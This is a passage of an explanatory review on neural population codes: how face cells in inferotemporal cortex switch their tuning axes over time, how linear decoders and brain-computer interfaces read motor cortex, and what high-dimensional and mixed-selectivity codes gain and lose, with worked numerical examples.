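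The familiar faces that drove a cell most strongly often lay near the middle of its axis. Weaker firing to familiar faces can't explain this on its own, because it would leave the faces ranked in the same order. Showing unfamiliar faces at low contrast, which should weaken responses without reordering them, did not change the axes. The axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces also still differed when She and colleagues compared 30 faces of each kind with closely matched features.

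A linear decoder fitted to unfamiliar faces recovered the features of familiar faces well from early activity and poorly from late activity. Familiarity was decodable in AM from 95 milliseconds, before the axes diverged. At that point, responses to familiar faces differed from responses to unfamiliar faces by a shift at right angles to the directions that carry facial features, which does not affect a feature decoder. The decoder did worse later because the directions that carry the features were no longer the same for familiar and unfamiliar faces.

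She and colleagues also silenced PR with a drug while recording from AM. The AM axes still diverged, so the change probably arises within IT. They speculate that moving familiar faces into their own subspace lets the network store many memories without disturbing the perception of new faces.

In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether face cells use the same axes for faces as for other objects. They recorded from ML and AM while monkeys viewed 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects, and described every picture by 60 features from AlexNet's fc6 layer. For each cell, they fitted one axis to its responses to objects and another to its responses to faces, using activity from 50 to 220 milliseconds. In ML, the object axes pointed consistently towards the face quadrant, as Bao and colleagues had found, while the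 face axes of the same cells pointed in many directions. The two sets of axes were essentially uncorrelated, and neither explained any of the variance in responses to the other kind of picture.

Analysis in 20-millisecond windows showed that a cell's face axis was aligned with its object axis between 50 and 100 milliseconds. After about 100 milliseconds, the face axis reversed in the plane of the first two components, so faces that had driven the cell strongly now drove it weakly. The axis clearly reversed in 62 per cent of cells in ML and 57 per cent in AM, where the change came later. The object axes did not change. The axis fitted to the whole response to faces therefore combined an early and a late axis that partly opposed each other.

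Shi and colleagues interpret the early phase as detecting that a face is present and the late phase as telling faces apart. Cells became tuned to new facial features in the late phase, and decoders using many cells identified faces better from late activity. With only a few cells, early activity worked better because it concentrates on the few features that vary most between faces.

Response strength did not trigger the switch. Pictures of animal bodies with the heads masked drove the cells harder than some faces did but did not change the axis, while some degraded faces changed it despite evoking weak responses. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Johannes Fahrenfort, who was not involved in the study, questioned the interpretation, saying the switch could instead reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience.

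The cause is also uncertain. The change appears in ML before AM, so feedback from AM cannot explain it. A simulated network in which cells inhibit their neighbours reproduced the reversal. Tsao told The Transmitter that early findings favour local circuits but that her team lacks conclusive evidence.

### How a linear code can defeat a linear decoder

The axis model still describes these cells, but the weights depend on the circumstances. For a given kind of picture and a given time window,

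r = c·f + c₀,

and both c and c₀ may differ for another kind of picture or another window. Suppose that a cell's weight for eye distance is 4 at 90 milliseconds and −4 at 130 milliseconds, with a constant of 20 both times. A face whose eyes are one unit further apart than average drives it at 24 and then at 16. The rule (r − 20)/4 gives the correct answer, 1, in the early window and −1 in the late one. Firing is a perfectly linear function of the feature in each window, but the decoder's answer has the wrong sign in the second. An experimenter who averaged over both windows would find a rate of 20 for every face and conclude that the cell ignores eye distance.

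Shi and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they reconstructed faces from the recorded activity of several hundred ML and AM cells. A decoder fitted to the early window failed completely on the late one, and vice versa. A decoder fitted to both windows produced reasonable reconstructions. The reversal of preferred axes may be one reason why decoding weights in IT change so quickly, even for a clear face with no background.

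If every cell reversed exactly, no fixed set of weights could work in both windows, since any weighted sum that gave 1 early would give −1 late. But more than a third of ML cells did not clearly reverse, and a decoder that relied on them might work in both windows, though probably less accurately. The failures show that weights learned in one window do not transfer to the other, but they do not rule out a set of weights that works in both. The finding by She and colleagues has the same limit, because they applied weights fitted only to unfamiliar faces.

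One proposal is that the brain would need different decoders for familiar and unfamiliar faces late in the response. A downstream area would then need a way to switch between them, perhaps using the early signal that a face is familiar. Nobody has shown that such a switch exists.

### Linear in which features?

Whether a cell's response counts as linear depends on the features the experimenter uses. Chang and Tsao fitted the axis model to the same cells but replaced the 50 shape and appearance features with 50 "Eigenface" features, which come from applying principal component analysis directly to the pixels of the faces. The variance explained fell from 57 to about 30 per cent. Features from a network they had trained to identify faces also gave about 30 per cent.

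Every response is linear in some feature. The exemplar cell in the table is nonlinear in eye distance and chin roundness, but its rate is 45 − 5d, which is linear in d, the face's distance from the cell's exemplar. Calling cells linear is therefore informative only if other constraints fix the features. Chang and Tsao used the same 50 features for all their cells, derived them from photographs without using neural activity, and tested the predictions on faces left out of the fit. Bao and colleagues had more freedom because they chose the AlexNet layer, fc6, that gave the highest decoding accuracy.

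The difference between the face axes and the object axes also depends on the feature space. No picture belonged to both sets, so a single axis might fit both faces and objects in a richer feature space. Shi and colleagues tested a narrower possibility, that an axis fitted to objects fails on faces merely because faces lie outside the range of the objects. They applied their method to artificial units from fc6, which have a single axis by construction, and the face and object axes were correlated. The method can therefore find a shared axis when one exists in that space, but the test cannot rule out a shared axis in another space.

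The reversal over time is harder to attribute to the choice of features. The monkey sees the same face at 90 and 130 milliseconds, so any fixed set of features has the same values at both times. If a cell prefers face A to face B early and B to A later, no fixed set of features can give it one unchanging axis. Shi and colleagues found the same dynamics when they replaced AlexNet with a network trained on faces. They also found the reversal in the firing rates, without using a feature space.

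## What have movement decoders and brain-computer interfaces shown about motor cortex?

The primary motor cortex (M1) and the premotor areas in front of it help to plan and produce voluntary movement. Engineers have used linear decoders to build brain-computer interfaces, which record neural activity in these areas, estimate the movement a person or animal intends, and move a cursor or robotic arm accordingly. These devices work well, but their success is weaker evidence about how motor cortex produces movement than it appears to be.

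### The population vector

Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, trained monkeys to reach from a central button to one of eight others, each 12.5 centimetres away in a different direction. They recorded 282 neurons in the arm area of M1. For 224 of them, the average firing rate followed

rate = b + k cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the reach and the cell's preferred direction, b is a baseline and k is the size of the modulation. This is the axis model of the face cells with the direction of a reach in place of facial features, because cos θ measures how far the reach extends along the preferred direction. The tuning is broad, and no cell fired for only one or two neighbouring directions. *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes similar tuning for the hand, where 132 of 176 neurons had preferred directions in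 a space of finger and wrist movements.

One cell's rate is as ambiguous about the direction of a reach as a visual cell's is about the tilt of a bar, so Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner combined the cells into a population vector. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction cᵢ, as long as the change in its rate from baseline, and the arrow flips if the rate has fallen:

P = Σ (rᵢ − bᵢ) cᵢ.

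Suppose four cells prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a modulation of 10, and the monkey reaches at 30 degrees.

| Preferred direction | Rate | Change from baseline | Contribution (rightward, upward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | +8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 90° | 25.0 | +5.0 | (0, 5.0) |
| 180° | 11.3 | −8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 270° | 15.0 | −5.0 | (0, 5.0) |

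The contributions add up to (17.3, 10), which correctly points at 30 degrees. If the electrode loses the 270-degree cell, the sum becomes (17.3, 5) and points at about 16 degrees. Two cells still measure the horizontal part of the reach but only one measures the vertical part, so the horizontal part gets twice the weight.

Putting cosine tuning into the sum gives the general rule. If m is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of the reach, then cos θᵢ = cᵢ·m, and with equal modulation P = k Σ (cᵢ·m) cᵢ. The horizontal component of P is k(mₓ Σcᵢₓ² + m_y Σcᵢₓcᵢ_y). When the preferred directions of N cells are evenly spread around the circle, Σcᵢₓ² is N/2 and Σcᵢₓcᵢ_y is zero, so the horizontal component is (kN/2)mₓ. The vertical component is likewise (kN/2)m_y. Hence P = (kN/2) m, which points exactly along the reach.

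Crickets have a natural version of the four-cell example. In *Theoretical Neuroscience*, Dayan and Abbott describe four neurons that signal the direction of a light air current, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Firing rates cannot be negative, so the cricket needs four cells to cover two axes. In simulations with realistic noise, the population vector differs from the wind's direction by about 6 degrees or less.

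*Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets in Three-Dimensional Space* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988) used a larger sample of 475 motor cortex cells and reported an average error of 14.6 degrees for the population vector. The vector's direction varied less as cells were added, but improved little beyond about 150. In one example, it pointed in the direction of the reach 160 milliseconds before the hand moved. When monkeys had to wait before reaching, it pointed towards the coming reach throughout the delay. Part of what the decoder reads is therefore preparatory activity that does not drive the muscles.

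### Correcting the bias and adding a model of movement

Real samples of cells rarely have evenly spread preferred directions. Emilio Salinas and Larry Abbott proposed the optimal linear estimator in 1994 to deal with this. Subtract each cell's baseline, divide by its modulation, and call the resulting list z. Stack the preferred directions as the rows of a matrix C. Cosine tuning then says that z = C m, and the least-squares solution for m is

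estimate = (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ z.

The term Cᵀz is the population vector, and (CᵀC)⁻¹ corrects its distortion. For the three remaining cells, CᵀC has 2 in the horizontal diagonal entry, 1 in the vertical one, and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the population vector (17.3, 5) by these entries gives (8.7, 5), which points at 30 degrees again. The remaining cells still carry all the information about direction, but the simple sum was distorted because it relied on the balance that the lost cell provided.

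*Bias, optimal linear estimation, and the differences between open-loop simulation and closed-loop performance* (Chase, Schwartz and Kass, 2009) gives an example with two cells that prefer 0 and 45 degrees. A reach at 0 degrees raises both cells' firing rates, and the population vector points at about 18 degrees. The optimal linear estimator correctly decodes 0 degrees by treating the first cell as a push towards −45 degrees and the second as a push towards 90 degrees. These directions differ from the cells' preferred directions because the estimator's weight for each cell depends on which other cells are in the sample.

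Both methods treat each moment separately, and a few hundredths of a second of spikes give a jittery estimate. Engineers can average the spike counts over several windows, or they can use a Kalman filter, which adds a model of how movements unfold. The simplest model assumes that velocity changes only a little from one moment to the next. The filter predicts the current velocity from its last estimate and then corrects the prediction with the new activity. In one dimension,

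estimate = prediction + K (reading − prediction), with K = V_p / (V_p + V_r),

where the reading is the velocity that the new spikes alone suggest, and V_p and V_r are the variances of the prediction and the reading. Suppose the prediction is 10 centimetres per second with variance 4, and the reading is 20 with variance 12. Then K is 0.25 and the estimate is 12.5. If the noise levels stay the same, K settles to a constant, so the output is a weighted sum of present and past activity and the decoder is still linear.

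*Comparison of brain–computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control* (Koyama, Chase and colleagues, 2009) tested these decoders on 88 recorded reaches and measured the squared error in hand velocity, given here in hundredths of (metres per second)².

| Decoder | 66 cells | 30 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Population vector | 2.33 | 3.78 |
| Optimal linear estimator | 1.46 | 2.22 |
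| Kalman filter | 1.02 | 1.39 |

A more elaborate decoder that allowed for curved tuning and more realistic spike noise scored 1.01 with 66 cells, about the same as the Kalman filter. Cosine tuning therefore described the cells well enough to decode these reaches. In simulations with much narrower tuning curves, the linear decoders did worse.

### From cursors to sentences

In *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices* (2002), Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz used a population vector from about 18 cells to let monkeys reach targets in a three-dimensional virtual space. Later systems use more cells and better filters. In *An Improved Unscented Kalman Filter Based Decoder for Cortical Brain-Machine Interfaces*, two monkeys using a refined Kalman filter acquired 98 and 85 per cent of their targets, at about 1.7 seconds per movement. A decoder that allowed nonlinear tuning modestly raised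 the rate of information transfer, from 0.67 to 0.74 bits per second.

People with paralysis can use the same methods because their motor cortex remains active when they attempt movements their bodies no longer make. In *High-performance neuroprosthetic control by an individual with tetraplegia* (2013), Collinger and colleagues used a linear decoder to let a woman control a robotic arm in seven dimensions, including hand position, orientation and grasp. She completed about 92 per cent of the target-based movements. In *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (2017), Pandarinath and colleagues used a Kalman filter to move a cursor over an on-screen keyboard, and the fastest of three participants typed 39 correct characters per minute.

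The same man later wrote more than twice as fast with a different kind of decoder. In *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, Willett and colleagues (2021) asked him to attempt to write letters by hand. A recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal memory of earlier inputs, turned the activity into text at 90 characters per minute with 94 per cent accuracy before any autocorrection. A fixed weighted sum handles handwriting poorly because the timing of a letter's strokes varies between attempts and nobody can see when an attempt begins. But the same recordings did contain a linear code for the pen's motion. When Willett and colleagues aligned and averaged repeated attempts at a letter, a linear decoder of pen velocity drew recognisable letter shapes.

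Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, decoded speech from the neural activity of a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys motor neurons. Their recurrent network estimated the probability of each speech sound, and a language model chose the most plausible sentence. The system produced 62 words per minute and got 24 per cent of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Card and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* and reached 97.5 per cent accuracy with the same vocabulary size over more than eight months in a man with ALS. The language model contributes to these scores, so they do not directly measure how much information the neurons carry.

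*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) describes a shift towards transformers, the type of network behind language models, and other sequence models. It includes one direct comparison with a linear method, from auditory rather than motor cortex. Listeners identified spoken digits 75 per cent of the time when a neural network reconstructed the sound from brain activity, and 45 per cent of the time when a linear method did. Most decoders still need fitting to each user, and those that rely on implanted microelectrodes often need frequent recalibration as the recordings change.

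Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found that imagined speech produces activity patterns highly correlated with those of attempted speech, and that a separate dimension of population activity distinguishes the two. Speech activity therefore still has visible linear structure, even though the best systems use nonlinear decoders to turn it into sentences.

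### Direction, muscles or dynamics?

Early success with the population vector encouraged the view that motor cortex encodes the direction of hand movement and that later stages control the muscles. Todorov (2000), in *Direct cortical control of muscle activation in voluntary arm movements*, argued that cells that simply drive muscles would show much the same activity. If a muscle pulls the hand along a fixed direction u and a reach requires a force F, the muscle's share is roughly F·u, the size of F times the cosine of the angle between them. A cell that only drives this muscle will therefore show cosine tuning, with u as its preferred direction. Muscles also weaken as they shorten faster, so the cell must fire more in faster movements and will appear to encode speed. Todorov's model reproduced many of the correlations that others had taken as evidence that motor cortex encodes hand movement.

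Changing the forearm's posture helps test whether primary motor cortex (M1) represents muscles or movements in space, because the same movement then needs different muscles. *Muscle and movement representations in the primary motor cortex* (Kakei, Hoffman and Strick, 1999) describes an experiment that rotated monkeys' forearms between wrist movements. About a third of the M1 cells changed their tuning as the muscles did, and half kept the same preferred direction in space. These results suggest that M1 represents both, but *A Review of Control Strategies in Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetic Systems* (2016) still treated the question as open.

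Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) rejected the choice between codes and proposed, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, that motor cortex generates patterns over time. In their account, preparatory activity sets the starting point in population space, connections among neurons carry the activity along a path from there, and the muscles receive weighted sums of that activity. They found planes in population space in which activity rotated in a consistent direction across many different reaches, although the reaches were not rhythmic. The two coordinates of a rotation vary like a sine and a cosine, and a circuit can combine them to build the alternating bursts of muscle activity that a reach requires.

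Such a generator also produces cosine tuning. Suppose the starting state depends linearly on the direction of the reach, x(0) = A m, and the connections rotate it, so that x(t) = R(t) A m. At any moment, each cell's activity relative to its baseline is the dot product of m with one row of R(t)A, which is cosine tuning. That row changes with time, so the cell's preferred direction turns during the movement, much as the preferred axes of face cells do. Averaging over the whole reach will still give a preferred direction for most cells, and a linear decoder will recover the reach.

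Rotations alone do not show whether motor cortex works as a dynamical system or represents movement through tuned cells. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning* (2016) showed that simulated cells with plain velocity tuning also produce rotations if their activity leads the hand by different delays. The rotations in real data depended on how activity was matched across reaches in a way that the simulated cells' rotations did not, which favours the dynamical account. A simulated recurrent network showed both rotations and directional tuning. A linear decoder can succeed under either account because it needs only a stable correlation between activity and movement.

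### Why success in a closed loop is weak evidence

Researchers test decoders in open loop, by reconstructing movements from recorded activity, or in closed loop, where the user watches the decoder's output and can respond to it. Closed-loop users can compensate for a mismatch between the decoder and the brain's code, so good control doesn't necessarily mean that the two match.

In the three-cell example, a monkey that aims at 30 degrees sees the cursor move at 16 degrees. If it aims at 49 degrees instead, the three cells together contribute (13.1, 7.6) and the cursor moves at 30 degrees. For cosine-tuned cells, any linear decoder of two-dimensional velocity converts aim into cursor motion through a 2 × 2 matrix. Unless that matrix collapses all motion onto one line, every target has an aim that reaches it. Even random weights would therefore normally allow control in principle, if the user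 could learn how aim now maps to cursor motion.

Chase and colleagues had a monkey steer a cursor to eight targets using the activity of 30 cells, while they switched between the population vector and a version of the optimal linear estimator. The monkey hit every target with both decoders, and the paths were fairly straight. When the researchers fed the spikes recorded under one decoder into the other, the paths bent towards one diagonal, and the reverse swap bent them towards the opposite diagonal. The monkey had evidently aimed differently depending on the decoder. It did not correct the uneven speeds that the population vector produces (in the three-cell example, the cursor moves twice as fast sideways as upwards), though the task gave it no particular reason to.

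The ranking of decoders changed as a result. Koyama and colleagues found that the population vector and the optimal linear estimator did not differ substantially in path length or variability in closed-loop control, despite the large gap in the table. Their best decoder, which smoothed the movement with a model like the Kalman filter's, shortened the paths by about 10 per cent. Users seem able to correct a steady bias but not random jitter. A theoretically better estimator that also corrected for shared noise between cells did worse, because a short calibration provided too little data to estimate all its parameters. Chase and colleagues report that the monkey gave up on it after several attempts.

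Neural activity can also change once the user takes control. For this reason, *Advantages of closed loop calibration in intracortical brain-computer interfaces* questions the usual practice of fitting a decoder while people with tetraplegia imagine controlling a cursor that moves by itself. In *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, predicting how three people would perform with new decoder settings required modelling the user and the task as well as the decoder.

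The best interface need not resemble a natural code. In *Less is more* (2025), 48 able-bodied people operated a simulated interface, and a decoder that chose among a small set of velocities clearly beat Kalman filters that allowed continuous control. It also beat a standard linear filter when a monkey used it with real neural recordings.

### Patterns that animals cannot easily produce

Failures in closed-loop control can be more informative than successes because they show the limits of an animal's ability to adapt. To study these limits, Sadtler and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded about 90 units in monkeys' motor cortex. The activity stayed mostly within a space of about ten dimensions because groups of neurons tend to rise and fall together. They then changed the decoder during the session. Some changes kept the decoder's reliance on those ten dimensions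 but altered how each one moved the cursor, while others required activity outside the usual space.

A two-cell example shows the difference. Suppose the cells always fire at equal rates, between 10 and 30 spikes per second, and the cursor's upward speed is r₁ + r₂ − 40. If the experimenter reverses the sign, the monkey can move the cursor up by producing the low rates that used to move it down. If the speed becomes r₁ − r₂ instead, every familiar pattern leaves the cursor still, and the monkey has to make the two cells fire at different rates to move it.

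The monkeys learned the first kind of change within a session but generally did poorly on the second, so poor motivation cannot easily explain the failure. But when Oby and colleagues trained monkeys on the second kind over several days, in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019), the animals developed new patterns.

Oby and colleagues (2025) next tested whether monkeys could change the order in which patterns of neural activity occur. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, monkeys moved a cursor back and forth between two targets by brain control. The population activity followed different paths in the two directions, even though a decoder could make the cursor's motion look similar. The researchers then gave the monkeys visual feedback about these paths and rewarded them for producing one of them in reverse. The monkeys could not do it, although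 they routinely produced each pattern along the path.

This result is hard to explain if each motor cortex cell independently adjusts its firing rate to the movement the animal intends. It fits better with the proposal by Churchland and colleagues that the circuit's connections determine which activity patterns can follow which. The 2025 experiment tested learning only over short periods, so it doesn't show whether weeks of practice could relax the limits on the order of patterns, as they relaxed the limits on which patterns the animals could produce.

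## What is gained and lost when a population code uses more dimensions?

In the monkeys that Sadtler and colleagues studied, the activity of about 90 recorded motor cortex units stayed within about ten dimensions. Other recordings seem to fill hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The number of dimensions limits how many different variables a linear decoder can read from the same neurons and affects how reliably it can read each one.

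### Measuring dimension

The dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of axes that can specify all of them. Two neurons that always fire at equal rates trace out a line, so their activity has one dimension. A little independent noise in each neuron scatters the points off the line and makes the count two, so a bare count of axes says little about real recordings. Researchers therefore weigh each axis by how much the activity varies along it. If principal component analysis gives variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

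D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Ten equal variances give 10. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one axis dominates.

The measured dimension depends on how many neurons the experimenter records. If N neurons have equal variances and the average squared correlation between pairs is c, the formula becomes D = N/(1 + (N − 1)c). With correlations of about 0.1, so that c is 0.01, D is about 9 for 10 neurons, 50 for 100 and 91 for 1,000, and it never exceeds 100. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that dimension grew in proportion to the number of neurons in rats' taste cortex, and grew faster between trials than during stimuli. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* extrapolates to larger populations and finds that the participation ratio grows more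 slowly than the number of neurons. Both results fit the formula, which is nearly linear for small N and flattens as N grows.

Noise also inflates the estimated dimensionality, because independent noise in 1,000 neurons fills 1,000 dimensions. Cross-validated principal component analysis removes this effect by using responses to two presentations of every stimulus. It finds the axes from the first set of responses, projects both sets onto them, and averages the product of the two projections over stimuli. If the stimulus contributes a variance of 1 along some axis and noise contributes 3, ordinary principal component analysis gives 4. The product averages 1, because the noise on the two presentations is independent and averages out.

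The number of conditions in an experiment limits how many dimensions the average responses can span. Eight conditions allow at most seven, however many neurons the animal has. An essay in The Transmitter points out that motor cortex activity has more dimensions across a broad set of movements than in the simple reaching tasks of earlier work. The essay also distinguishes intrinsic dimension from embedding dimension. A curve that winds through three-dimensional space has one intrinsic dimension, since a single number locates any point on it, but three embedding dimensions. Linear decoders depend on the embedding dimension, which is what "dimension" means here.

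### How many groupings can a flat boundary read?

Suppose an experiment has eight conditions and a decoder must answer yes or no to each. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the answers, including all yes and all no. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for how many of these assignments a flat boundary can produce when the points representing the conditions are in general position. In three dimensions, this means that no four points lie in one plane.

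Cover's argument adds the points one at a time. Any grouping that a boundary can produce for the existing points gives at least one grouping when a new point arrives. It gives two if the boundary can be slid through the new point without crossing any other, since the point can then fall on either side. Boundaries forced to pass through a given point have one dimension less to work with. So the count for P + 1 points in d dimensions is the count for P points in d dimensions plus the count for P points in d − 1. Working this through gives

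number of groupings = 2 × [1 + C(P − 1, 1) + C(P − 1, 2) + … + C(P − 1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k things from n. For eight points in three dimensions the sum is 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128.

| Dimensions | Readable groupings of eight conditions, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 58 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 198 |
| 5 | 240 |
| 6 | 254 |
| 7 | 256 |

Three dimensions give exactly half. The decoder then has four adjustable numbers, three weights and a constant, so it handles two points per adjustable number, the same ratio as in the capacity for single points.

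Real task conditions are often not in general position. Suppose the eight conditions are all the combinations of two colours, two shapes and two sizes, and every neuron's rate is a sum of separate effects of colour, shape and size. The eight points then lie at the corners of a (possibly slanted) cube, and a flat boundary can produce only 104 of the 256 groupings. The exclusive-or problem recurs on every face of the cube, because the four corners of a face lie in one plane.

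Adding more neurons of the same kind doesn't add dimensions, even if each has linear mixed selectivity, because sums of three effects span at most three dimensions. A neuron that responds to a particular combination, like neuron 3 in the matching task, adds a fourth. Enough different nonlinear neurons can supply all seven: one each for colour, shape and size, one for each of the three pairwise agreements, and one that depends on all three variables together. With n two-valued variables, additive neurons span at most n dimensions and nonlinear ones at most 2ⁿ − 1.

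Shattering dimensionality applies this count to recorded data, measuring the share of groupings that a linear decoder can read out. For the cube, that share is 104/256, or 41 per cent. Many researchers count only the splits into two equal halves. Eight conditions have 35 such splits, and seven of them (20 per cent) are readable from the cube. These are the three variables themselves and four "majority" splits, such as the one that separates conditions with at least two of red, round and large from the rest. With noisy recordings, researchers usually train a decoder on each split and average the decoders' accuracy on held-out trials.

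### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, supports planning, rules and short-term memory, and its neurons are hard to label by function. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell served only one task, two or three tasks would use up all the cells. They conclude that many cells take part in several tasks and behave differently in each.

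Rigotti, Barak and colleagues measured how this mixing affects dimension in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). Two monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In some blocks they judged whether a later sequence matched, and in others they used eye movements to pick out the two objects in the same order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions. Many of the 237 neurons analysed had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One, for example, responded when the second object was A or D, but only in the eye-movement task and only when the first object was C.

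Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of the 2²⁴ groupings a linear decoder could produce on held-out trials, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimension. The maximum is 24, when every grouping is readable. In the delay after the second object, the estimate for the recorded activity rose towards 24 as they included more neurons. For simulated cells that each responded to a single variable, with matching noise, it stayed below 8. This agrees with a direct count, since additive responses to four first objects, four second objects and two tasks can span at most 7 dimensions (3 + 3 + 1).

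Rigotti and colleagues combined neurons recorded in separate sessions. To go beyond 237 cells, they created artificial ones by reusing a recorded cell's responses with the object labels swapped. The extrapolation therefore assumes that the brain contains cells with the same kinds of tuning for other objects. They checked that the procedure did not itself create extra dimensions.

The researchers also compared correct and error trials in the 12-condition eye-movement task, using the 121 neurons with enough error trials. The dimension was close to 12 on correct trials and dropped sharply on error trials. Yet a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects equally well on error trials, so the monkeys had not just forgotten what they saw. The gap in dimension remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of each cell's selectivity, but almost vanished when they subtracted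 the nonlinear part. Differences in firing rate and single-cell variability did not explain the drop.

Rigotti and colleagues took this as a sign that the monkeys needed the nonlinear responses to choose correctly. But the evidence is a correlation, and a mixture of different kinds of failure would also make the combination-specific responses inconsistent from trial to trial, which lowers the number of groupings a decoder can read. Work in mice found something similar in a task that does require a combination. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less information about the exclusive-or of two cues when the mice chose wrongly, although they finished those trials at a normal pace.

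### What extra dimensions do to noise

Neurons' firing rates are limited, so extra dimensions have to share a finite signal. Suppose each of the eight combinations of colour, shape and size lies 3.5 units from their average, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise in any direction. The squared distance is then about 12. In the cube, each of the three variables contributes 4 to this total, so every combination lies 2 units from the boundary between colours. If all seven dimensions are equally strong, each contributes 12/7, and the distance to that boundary shrinks to 1.3 units.

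| Error rate | Cube, three dimensions | Seven equal dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the colour | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Reading one particular pairing of colour and shape against the other (exclusive-or) | about 30% | 9.5% |
| Identifying which of the eight conditions occurred | 6.7% | at most 3.1% |

A linear readout of the seven-dimensional code is four times less accurate for a single variable, but it can separate the eight conditions into any two groups. It also identifies the full condition more reliably, because the seven-dimensional code places all eight conditions at equal distances from one another, whereas the three-dimensional code places them at the corners of a cube, where each has three close neighbours.

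Whether mixed selectivity makes a code fragile depends on what the rest of the brain has to read from it. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* simulates a network with increasing noise in its input. Units that responded to complex combinations lost that selectivity fastest, and the network's performance declined along with its mixed selectivity. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes can represent information more reliably in general, without assuming a linear readout. It tests this idea on recordings from monkeys' parietal cortex during a task with two unrelated features, where mixing them would not have helped any linear decoder the animal needed.

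The direction of the noise also matters. If all the neurons' fluctuations shift activity along the coding direction, recording more cells doesn't help, but a decoder can avoid noise that is spread over other dimensions. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* examines about 20,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex of each of five mice as they viewed stripes tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. It reports that information about these small differences in tilt kept growing as the analysis included more cells.

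### Learning from a few examples

A code that allows every grouping of the conditions does not help an animal choose between groupings. Suppose an animal learns from a large red circle and a large red square that circles are rewarded. In the cube, the difference between the two responses is the coding direction for shape, and a decoder that uses it classifies the other six conditions correctly. In the code with seven equal dimensions, each of the other six conditions is as far from the circle as from the square, so a decoder built the same way performs at chance. The animal would have to learn every condition separately. Some codes have many dimensions and still generalise, because a few variables account for a larger share of the signal.

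Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, showed that extra dimensions can help learning from few examples when those dimensions describe how examples of one concept differ from each other. Their learner averages the responses to a few examples of each concept and assigns a new image to the concept with the nearer average.

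In a simple case, a new image is classified using one stored example of each of two concepts. Suppose each concept's examples all lie a distance R from its true average, scattered evenly over D dimensions. The averages are sR apart, and the two concepts scatter in separate directions, at right angles to the line between the averages. The image is then assigned to the wrong concept when its scatter points far enough away from that of the stored example. The chance of this is roughly Φ(−½ s²√D), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.7, the error is about 16 per cent when D is 16 and 2.5 per cent when D is 64. The error falls because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so one unusual example does less damage.

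Manifold capacity, by contrast, falls as D rises. The two results are compatible because capacity requires a boundary that puts every possible view of every object on the correct side, while the few-shot learner has to classify only a typical image correctly. Sorscher and colleagues also reported that their learner reached high accuracy on natural visual concepts with recorded macaque IT activity as its input. Spreading the *conditions* over many dimensions therefore impairs learning, while spreading out the variation within a concept can do little harm or even help.

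### Thousands of dimensions in visual cortex

Stringer and colleagues (2019) studied the dimensionality of neural responses to rich stimuli. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, they recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of mice viewing natural images, and applied cross-validated principal component analysis. The variance along the nth component fell roughly as 1/n, a power law with no cutoff between signal and noise.

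Estimates of a population code's dimensionality can depend strongly on the measure used. If activity has 10,000 components and the variance of the nth is proportional to 1/n, the participation ratio is about 58, yet it takes about 3,800 components to account for 90 per cent of the variance.

Stringer and colleagues proved that a smooth code cannot have a much flatter spectrum. The simplest case is a stimulus with one property that runs in a circle, such as the angle of a rotating pattern. The population's response is then a sum of waves, each of which goes through some number of cycles, k, as the angle goes round once. When the angle changes slightly, a wave with k cycles moves the response k times as far as a wave of the same size with one cycle, so its contribution to the squared movement is k² times its variance. If the variances fall as 1/n^α, the total squared movement stays finite only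 when α is greater than 3. Otherwise the fast waves dominate, and in a very large population an imperceptible change in the angle would move the response a long way.

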